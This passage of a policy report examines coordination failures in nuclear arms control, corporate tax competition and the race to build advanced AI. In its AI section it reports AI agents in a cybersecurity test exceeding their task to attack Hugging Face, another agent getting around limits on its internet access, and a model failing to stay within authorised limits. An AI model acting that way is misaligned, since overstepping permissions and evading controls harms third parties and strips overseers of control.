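The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 the total had fallen to 12,241, with about 90 per cent held by the United States and Russia, according to figures cited by Geo News. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* describes how the American and Soviet leaders jointly declared in 1985 that nuclear war cannot be won, which helped prepare for treaties in 1987 and 1991. But the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for such large arsenals, and in 1991 both governments withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

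The last treaty in the series was New START, which took effect in 2011. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) lists the treaty's limits for each country as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. Each side had a reason to exceed these limits, since a larger force might destroy more of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If both expanded, they would spend more and neither would gain.

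Twice a year, each government gave the other a detailed list of its missiles, bombers and bases. It also reported movements and other changes as they happened. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted the warheads on it.

A few such checks can deter a lot of cheating. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors choose ten missiles at random each year. They have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation in the first year, and about an 88 per cent chance over two years.

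The two sides had made 328 inspections when the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes. In early 2025, however, the US State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during part of 2024. Inspections could have helped settle whether it had.

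The treaty also left out many weapons. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. This helps explain why experts quoted by Fox News put each side's deployed warheads at about 1,700. The treaty did not limit short-range weapons or warheads in storage. China, which has an estimated 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, was not part of it. Thomas DiNanno, the US official in charge of arms control, cited China's expansion and Russia's short-range weapons as reasons to let the treaty end.

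New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its main limits while Russia and the United States negotiated a replacement, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The two countries may have reached a looser understanding, as Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). After those six months, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), described no contact between the governments on a new agreement. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, and Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, saw no sign that the Americans had exceeded them.

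This restraint may be hard to sustain. Satellite images show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Either country could therefore secretly add warheads to its existing missiles, which is quicker than building new ones, and the other might assume it had done so.

In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limiting weapons. Trump said China had offered to stop its expansion if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks, but that may not mean a change of policy. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'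 from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

Some Cold War arrangements have outlasted New START. The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, and both run 24-hour centres for urgent messages. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used their centre to assure the Kremlin that their military alert was not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests extending both measures to China.

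It also discusses a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for all three countries. China might accept this because it would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. But for the same reason, the limit would do little to restrain China for now, much like the treaties in Barrett's models that attract many members by requiring little of them.

### What eight decades without nuclear war show

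None of Russell's three outcomes came about by the end of the century. He was wrong to think that only a world government could prevent a catastrophe for that long. But a dangerous situation can last for decades without ending in disaster. If there is a fixed probability *p* of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test without one is

(1 − *p*)⁷⁷

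| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The peaceful record is about 48 times as likely if the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent as if it was 5 per cent, so it is strong evidence against the higher figure. But it is only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Over the next century, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would add up to a risk of one in ten, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent to almost two in three.

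The real risk of nuclear war has also varied from year to year, and may at times have been high. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosives near a Soviet submarine to force it to surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 American computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

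*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by the British policy institute Chatham House, lists 13 such incidents. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all 13 would have been about 51 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would have been about 25 per cent. No one knows the true figures. The near misses may show that the world was lucky, or that there were enough safeguards to catch mistakes.

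The record is also biased because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it. Bostrom described the same bias for planets where life survived. It matters less for smaller wars, since survivors could record them.

Treaties may deserve only part of the credit for the peace, even if it was not mainly luck. Both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker, and fear of retaliation would have restrained them without any agreement. Arms control probably helped, since the two governments set up an emergency hotline after the Cuban crisis and agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences, which left each able to retaliate. But they kept their weapons. Assadi treats the failure to disarm as a collective action problem, which makes the remaining risk of extinction from nuclear war partly the result of a failure to coordinate.

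### How agreements fail, and when they hold

The four cases include five ways in which an agreement can fail.

| Failure | Examples | What affected the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the NPT; China was outside New START | Trade limits and payments brought everyone into the Montreal Protocol |
| Hidden cheating | The Soviet biological programme; illegal CFC-11 | Scientists could detect CFC-11 in the air, but had no such test for secret laboratories |
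| Exit | North Korea left the NPT; New START expired | Sanctions did not bring North Korea back, and the US and Russia had no replacement ready |
| Narrow scope | New START left out short-range and stored warheads | Both countries could compete in weapons that the treaty did not limit |
| Dependence on the strongest members | The US rejected inspections of biological sites; disputes involving the US and Russia blocked NPT reviews | Other members could not overrule them |

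Under the Montreal Protocol, the NPT and New START in its first decade, members agreed on what counted as a violation, and others could often detect one before it did irreversible harm. Restraint also required fairly little sacrifice from most of the countries whose cooperation mattered. Substitutes for CFCs soon became available, most states without nuclear weapons felt safe enough without them, and 1,550 warheads were plenty for deterrence. The most powerful members of each agreement wanted it to work, and used money, trade or military alliances to bring others in.

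A weapon that a state could develop secretly and use decisively would meet none of these conditions. The Soviet biological weapons programme came close to this case, although it never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

Slow competition between whole societies is difficult to restrain for other reasons. Each of these treaties restricted a few products that inspectors or scientists could hope to identify. To protect the values Bostrom worries about, countries would have to agree to limit almost any way of getting ahead by sacrificing those values, including ways nobody has thought of yet. They would also have to keep that agreement for centuries, whereas New START lasted 15 years.

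## Can national regulation hold when firms and capital can move?

A government can make a rule for everyone within its borders and punish whoever breaks it, which treaties struggle to do between states. But a company that dislikes the rule may move abroad, and other governments that want its jobs and taxes have a reason to offer weaker rules. Bostrom expects the same problem for countries that protect values that make them less competitive. Corporate tax is a good test of this argument because economists have studied it for decades.

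### Why governments cut corporate tax

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) reports that the global average statutory corporate tax rate, the rate written into law, fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018.

Governments compete partly for real investment, such as factories, and partly for profits that companies can move on paper. Suppose a drug company develops a medicine in Germany and sells it there, but its subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the patent. The German business pays the subsidiary to use the patent, which shifts profit from Germany to the low-tax country without anyone having to move or change jobs.

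A small country can gain by cutting its corporate tax rate to attract foreign profits, even if the new rate is very low. If its own firms make €10 billion in profit, a 25 per cent tax raises €2.5 billion. If it cuts the rate to 5 per cent and attracts €100 billion in foreign profits, it raises €5.5 billion. The countries that lose those profits lose €25 billion in tax if they also charge 25 per cent. A large country whose firms make €1,000 billion would lose revenue from the same cut, going from €250 billion to €55 billion even if it attracted the same €100 billion.

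Tørsløv and colleagues estimated how much profit companies shift by comparing foreign and local firms in tax havens. Local firms there typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages, while foreign firms in Ireland reported 8 dollars. Differences in how much capital the firms used could explain no more than a tenth of the excess profit in havens. They estimate that in 2015 multinationals shifted to havens 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries. A separate method, based on havens' receipts from services and from interest within companies, gave similar results.

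Some critics dispute what such figures mean. One is Hodge, who wrote *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours lower taxes. Hodge objects to confusing competition between governments with lawbreaking by companies. But profit shifting can weaken a country's tax system even when it is legal.

### How much of the fall did competition cause?

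Most countries still tax corporate profits, although in the simplest economic models capital moves freely among many small countries and competition drives the tax on it down to zero. In 2025, OECD data covered 145 countries and territories, of which only 11 had a zero rate or no corporate tax and 26 had rates of 30 per cent or more. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly rich countries that also hosts wider tax negotiations.) Devereux and Loretz (2012), in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, point out that a company may accept a higher tax to be near its customers or other firms in its industry.

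There is still good evidence that governments respond to one another's corporate tax rates. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, studied 21 countries from 1982 to 1999. They found such responses only among countries without capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders. They attribute the fall in tax rates over that period almost entirely to countries relaxing these controls.

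The link with capital controls favours competition as the explanation for why rates fell together. Rates could also have fallen together because governments adopted the same ideas about good tax policy, or because voters compared their taxes with their neighbours', but neither requires capital to move. *Corporate tax competition* (Heimberger, 2021) combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and also found signs of competition, although the results varied with the methods used.

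The strongest evidence on the other side is that revenue held up. Many governments removed deductions while they cut rates, so companies paid tax on more of their income, and profits probably rose as well. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), corporate tax raised an average of 3.5 per cent of national output in 2023. In low-income countries, the figure rose from 0.8 per cent in 2000 to 3.1 per cent. However, nobody knows how much governments would have collected without having to compete.

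The average rate has also stopped falling. According to the OECD, it fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to 21.5 per cent in 2019, and was 21.2 per cent in both 2020 and 2026. RegFollower, a tax news site, reports that the OECD suggests governments stopped cutting partly because they expected a global minimum tax. That can only be part of the explanation, since rates levelled off before countries agreed on the tax in 2021, although negotiations had already begun.

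### How the global minimum tax works

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country. The rules cover groups with yearly revenue of €750 million or more, and the first countries began applying them in 2024.

Suppose a company makes €100 million in a low-tax country and pays €5 million there, a rate of 5 per cent. The rules allow it to exclude some of that profit, say €20 million, to reflect its staff and physical assets there. It then owes a top-up of €8 million, which is the 10 percentage points needed to reach the 15 per cent minimum, charged on the other €80 million. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) describes the order in which countries may collect the top-up.

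| Which countries apply the rules | Who collects the €8 million |
|---|---|
| The low-tax country | The low-tax country, through its own top-up tax |
| The parent company's country, but not the low-tax country | The parent company's country |
| Neither of these, but other countries where the group operates | Those countries, in proportion to the group's staff and physical assets there |
| None of them | Nobody |

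The company pays €13 million in the first three cases. If the profit would otherwise be taxed at 25 per cent, moving it now saves the company €12 million instead of €20 million. The low-tax country can no longer offer the larger saving, and if it stays out of the arrangement, another government collects €8 million that it could have collected itself.

Governments gain revenue by enforcing the minimum tax, which makes their threat to enforce it easier to believe. This avoids a problem that weakened the climate clubs discussed earlier, whose members lost money when they penalised outsiders. Ireland, which long attracted multinationals with a 12.5 per cent rate, now charges its own top-up tax. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the Irish government expects the tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in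 the longer term.

The number of countries that apply the tax has grown quickly. KPMG's *OECD clarifies GIR central filing* (2026) puts the number at 37 for 2024, or 38 with Cyprus, which is outside the OECD's negotiating group. By August 2026, more than 60 had implemented it, according to GGI.

However, countries can still compete under the minimum tax. The 15 per cent minimum is well below the average statutory rate, which leaves them room to undercut one another above it. They can also compete through subsidies, and the rules treat some refundable tax credits more favourably than ordinary tax cuts.

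A government might also try to charge no tax except to companies that would otherwise owe a top-up tax in another country. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) reports that guidance from September 2026 generally does not count such conditional taxes towards the 15 per cent minimum. Countries have so far judged for themselves whether their laws follow the common rules, but other members will now begin to review those laws.

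### The exemption for American companies

The United States helped negotiate the minimum tax but never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then drafted a tax on investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair to American companies. The taxes they objected to included the last of the three methods of collecting the minimum tax. They dropped the proposal in June after the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, accepted an exemption for American companies.

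The wider group of 147 countries and territories approved the details in January 2026. According to EY (2026), other governments can no longer collect the top-up from US-based groups, either as a parent company's country or as a backstop. The country where an American company books its profit can still charge its own top-up. The official justification, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits strictly enough. Any country with suitable laws can apply for the same treatment, but RSM notes that only the United States qualified when the deal was announced.

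The American minimum tax on foreign profits is weaker than the global rules in one important way, because it pools income from all foreign countries. If a company makes €100 million in a country that charges 5 per cent and another €100 million in one that charges 25 per cent, it pays 15 per cent on average, which is enough to avoid any further US tax on those profits. The global rules apply to each country separately, so the company would owe a top-up on its profits in the first country.

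By late 2026 governments were writing the exemption into law. An Irish bill applies it from the start of 2026 but keeps Ireland's own top-up tax on American groups (Legal 500, *Irish Finance Bill*, 2026). In Belgium, the Constitutional Court let an American business group continue its challenge to the backstop because the rule might still affect American companies' Belgian subsidiaries (Pinner, *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*, 2026).

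The minimum tax shows that independent countries can enforce a common rule without a world authority, since each uses its own tax office and courts and raises revenue by doing so. It also shows how much they depend on the strongest state. Tørsløv and colleagues found that about half the profits shifted to havens belonged to companies with American parents. A haven that charges those companies no top-up may again be able to offer them a real saving, because other governments have given up the power to tax it away. The exemption for American companies leaves domestic top-ups in place, so it is too early to say whether havens will forgo them to compete for American profits.

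### When strict rules spread

Competition can also make rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". California set strict limits on car exhaust, and German carmakers built cleaner cars to sell there. They then supported stricter rules in Europe, where they had an advantage over French and Italian rivals that had not made the same investment.

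Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, describes a similar process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies often follow European Union rules worldwide even where no local law requires it. She gives five conditions for this:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its government has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses stricter rules than other places do.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers. Capital can move to avoid them.
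- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make separate versions for different markets.

The last condition depends on costs. Suppose the strict version of a product costs €2 more per unit, and a second production line for a cheaper version costs €50 million a year. A company that sells 10 million units a year outside Europe would save only €20 million by selling the cheaper version there, so it sells the strict one everywhere. If it sold more than 25 million, the second line would save it money.

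Apple has followed one EU rule worldwide and another only in the EU. After the EU required phones to use a common type of charging port, Apple put that port on new iPhones worldwide in 2023. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, it at first allowed them only in the EU, because it could easily change software by region.

The California effect also depended on a higher authority, and a central authority can stop governments from raising their standards as well as from lowering them. US federal law lets California set its own car standards if it gets a waiver, and lets other states copy them. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the waivers for several of California's newest rules, and the state sued.

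### Is there a general race to the bottom?

The evidence from environmental policy is mostly against a race to the bottom. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) found that the environmental policies of 24 industrial countries became much more alike between 1970 and 2000. They attributed this mainly to international agreements and to governments learning from one another, and found no sign that regulatory competition played a part. Shapiro and Walker (2018) found that air pollution from American factories fell by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008 while production grew. Most of the reduction came from making the same products more cleanly, and they attributed most of it to stricter regulation. If the main cause had been dirty industries moving abroad, the mix of products made in the United States would have changed more.

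Some industries do move, however. Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986 and found that net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most. For most companies, these costs matter less than wages, transport and access to customers, so a government can impose them without driving away much business. Strict rules are harder to keep where compliance is a large share of production costs and the product is easy to ship.

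For example, if making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price is €80 a tonne, a European producer that pays in full spends an extra €160 per tonne of steel. The EU therefore charges importers for the carbon released in making certain goods. In December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen this levy, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government that charges its own keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. This incentive is much like the one the minimum tax creates. But the levy does not help European steelmakers compete for customers outside the EU.

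Competition and trade can push labour standards down or up. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found that when standards fell in other countries, a country tended to lower its own. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for written laws, and strongest where standards were already weak. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found that developing countries had stronger labour laws when they exported to countries with strong laws, but the link was weaker for labour practices. A government can pass a strong law to satisfy foreign customers, then leave it unenforced to attract factories. Importing countries can test a car's emissions when it arrives, but they can't learn how many hours a garment worker had to work by inspecting a shirt.

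### What one country can restrain

A country acting alone is most effective at restraining competition among businesses that have to operate there, such as hospitals, landlords and shops. If every landlord must install fire alarms, none can undercut the others by leaving them out, and none can avoid the rule by moving the building abroad. A country can also set rules for foreign products if their makers need its customers. It has less control over goods made for export and profits that firms can shift abroad on paper, where it needs other governments to act too.

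National law is even less effective against rivalry between governments. A country can ban its own companies from making a weapon, but it can't stop a foreign government from developing the same weapon by denying it access to a market it doesn't need. Similarly, AI laws can bind a foreign developer that wants customers in the country, but not a foreign military project.

A large market also does not give permanent protection against the slow decline that Bostrom describes. The EU produced more than a quarter of the world's output in 1990 and produces about a sixth today, measured at market exchange rates, mainly because other regions grew faster. In the earlier example, a company would start making the cheaper version once its sales outside Europe passed 25 million units. If strict rules slowed a region's growth even slightly, the region would gradually lose the market power that had led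 others to follow those rules.

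## Are agreements and rules slowing the race to build advanced AI?

Advanced AI is close to the hardest case for a treaty, because developers can do much of the work in secret and the first to succeed might gain an advantage that nobody could reverse. Companies and governments are already competing to build it, with no world authority to restrain them. By late 2026 they had tried pledges, pauses, laws and talks between the two leading powers.

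### How a race uses up safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, winning depends more on capability than on taking fewer precautions.

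A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the extra risk costs it *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives

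*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both lead to less safety. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when *µ* is 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
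| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close may lose the race if it is careful. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could and would cut corners to overtake it.

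Adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a larger race is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With *µ* at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

Two teams in such a race have a coordination problem. With *µ* at 2, enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, an agreement to take every precaution would raise each team's average payoff from 0.29 to 0.5. But a team 0.3 behind in capability would get nothing by keeping the agreement, while it could cut its safety to just under 0.7, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.7. If its enmity were only 0.2, it would get 0.8 from the leader's success, so it would have no reason to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

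An agreement needs verification, but inspectors could check a team's precautions without telling its rivals how capable it is, so verification need not reveal the information that makes the race worse. The model leaves out later rounds in which teams could punish cheating, and it assumes that the winner takes everything. Real developers can lose customers or face lawsuits if their products do harm, which gives them some reason to be careful even when they are behind.

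### What the companies have done

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

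Similarly, the leader in the model is only as careful as its lead allows. The revision is also a clear example of competitive degradation, because Anthropic gave up a commitment it valued when keeping it risked putting the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's day-to-day precautions did not necessarily get worse, and later in the year it and OpenAI both stopped some work for safety reasons.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test went beyond their task and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September, another agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume when confident in its new safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved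 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, and no treaty or law required them. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since an agent that escapes its controls can harm the developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a risk that fell mostly on other people.

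Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to slow down before anything goes wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that they should improve AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He was reacting partly to the Hugging Face attack and partly to the growing use of AI to build its own successors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

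- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training and safeguards and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step on its own. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also endorsed the essay, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

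Evaluators inside a company can notice a broken promise much sooner than outsiders can. As in the earlier model of repeated dealings, an agreement is easier to keep when cheating is found sooner. But evaluators alone cannot slow anyone down, because they can only check a company against limits it has accepted. The second step would set such limits, but competition law may prevent rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

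Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which limits how much time the first two steps can gain. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and drop to half speed while their Chinese rivals continue as before. The Chinese catch up after 16 months, in which the Americans make eight months' progress and so gain eight extra months for safety work. If the Americans slowed only to three-quarters speed, the Chinese would take 32 months to catch up, but the Americans would still gain only eight. A side that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead without being overtaken. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would require a lead of that length or a slowdown in China as well. He therefore supports tighter controls on advanced chips and on the theft and copying of models, which might lengthen the lead.

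In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this with principles for AI legislation and a list of voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices.

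Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this can work but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field), which encourages others to race. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate, and adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Whether Anthropic's presence helps on balance depends on how much faster its rivals move because of it, which nobody has measured.

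### Laws and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could also meet all these commitments without slowing its research.

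The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which sets rules for general-purpose models, those that can perform many tasks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

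The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. That might well exceed what the company saved by skipping some tests, but it is less likely to exceed the value of winning a race for superintelligence.

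A developer can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta decided not to release an image-and-text model there, citing uncertainty about regulation. And the Act exempts military uses. It may lead companies that want European customers to take better precautions, but it sets no limit on how powerful a model they may train.

American politicians disagree about whether to limit advanced AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, who calls AI "SI", for superintelligence, told an audience in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

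### The US–China dialogue

Trump had nevertheless agreed with Xi Jinping in September to hold regular talks about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements from both governments, which match closely, though only the American one mentions superintelligence. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

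The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, China might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could help, as the Americans' message to Moscow did on 11 September 2001. Each side benefits from receiving such a warning and usually from sending one, so the arrangement needs little enforcement. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

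China's vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round of talks in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The newspaper also reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through their existing trade negotiations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, argued that the two governments should then discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to common rules.

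Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

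According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Changing a weapon from human approval to automatic fire may take only a software update, which satellites could not detect. Both governments could also keep this promise while building more powerful AI as fast as they can.

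The United States and China were still competing over chips that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been able to rent computing power. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

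In the race model, chip controls could make the leader more or less careful. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.8. If the controls extended the lead to 0.5 but raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to about 0.63. The controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Both effects are hard to estimate in advance.

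### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rival states to restrain one another without a treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that fears a rival is about to gain decisive power from AI could sabotage the project. It might begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from rushing to superintelligence.

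The payoff table from the start of this report can show how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Restraint on both sides is worth 3 to each state. Suppose a state that races gets 5 if its project survives and 1 if a rival wrecks it. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing is worth 5 − 4*q*, which is less than 3 only when *q* is above 50 per cent. If a successful project were worth 50, because it brought lasting dominance, sabotage would have to succeed more than about 96 per cent of the time.

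Sabotage could become less reliable as developers improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. A government might doubt that its rival would risk war over a data centre, continue with its project, and then be attacked.

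Rivals would also find it hard to know when to act, because an AI project about to become decisive would give no obvious sign, unlike a nuclear attack. A rival that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on suspicion could mean bombing a centre for drug research. A state could also gain a decisive lead without any visible construction if a new training method made much better use of its existing chips. If a rival then destroyed the data centre, the state would still know the method and could try again elsewhere.

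Hendrycks and colleagues answer the charge of recklessness by saying that they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not advocating attacks. States already have the means to sabotage one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by agreeing in advance how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of a project to know that it is harmless. These measures would require cooperation, so MAIM might work best as a way to punish violations of an agreement.

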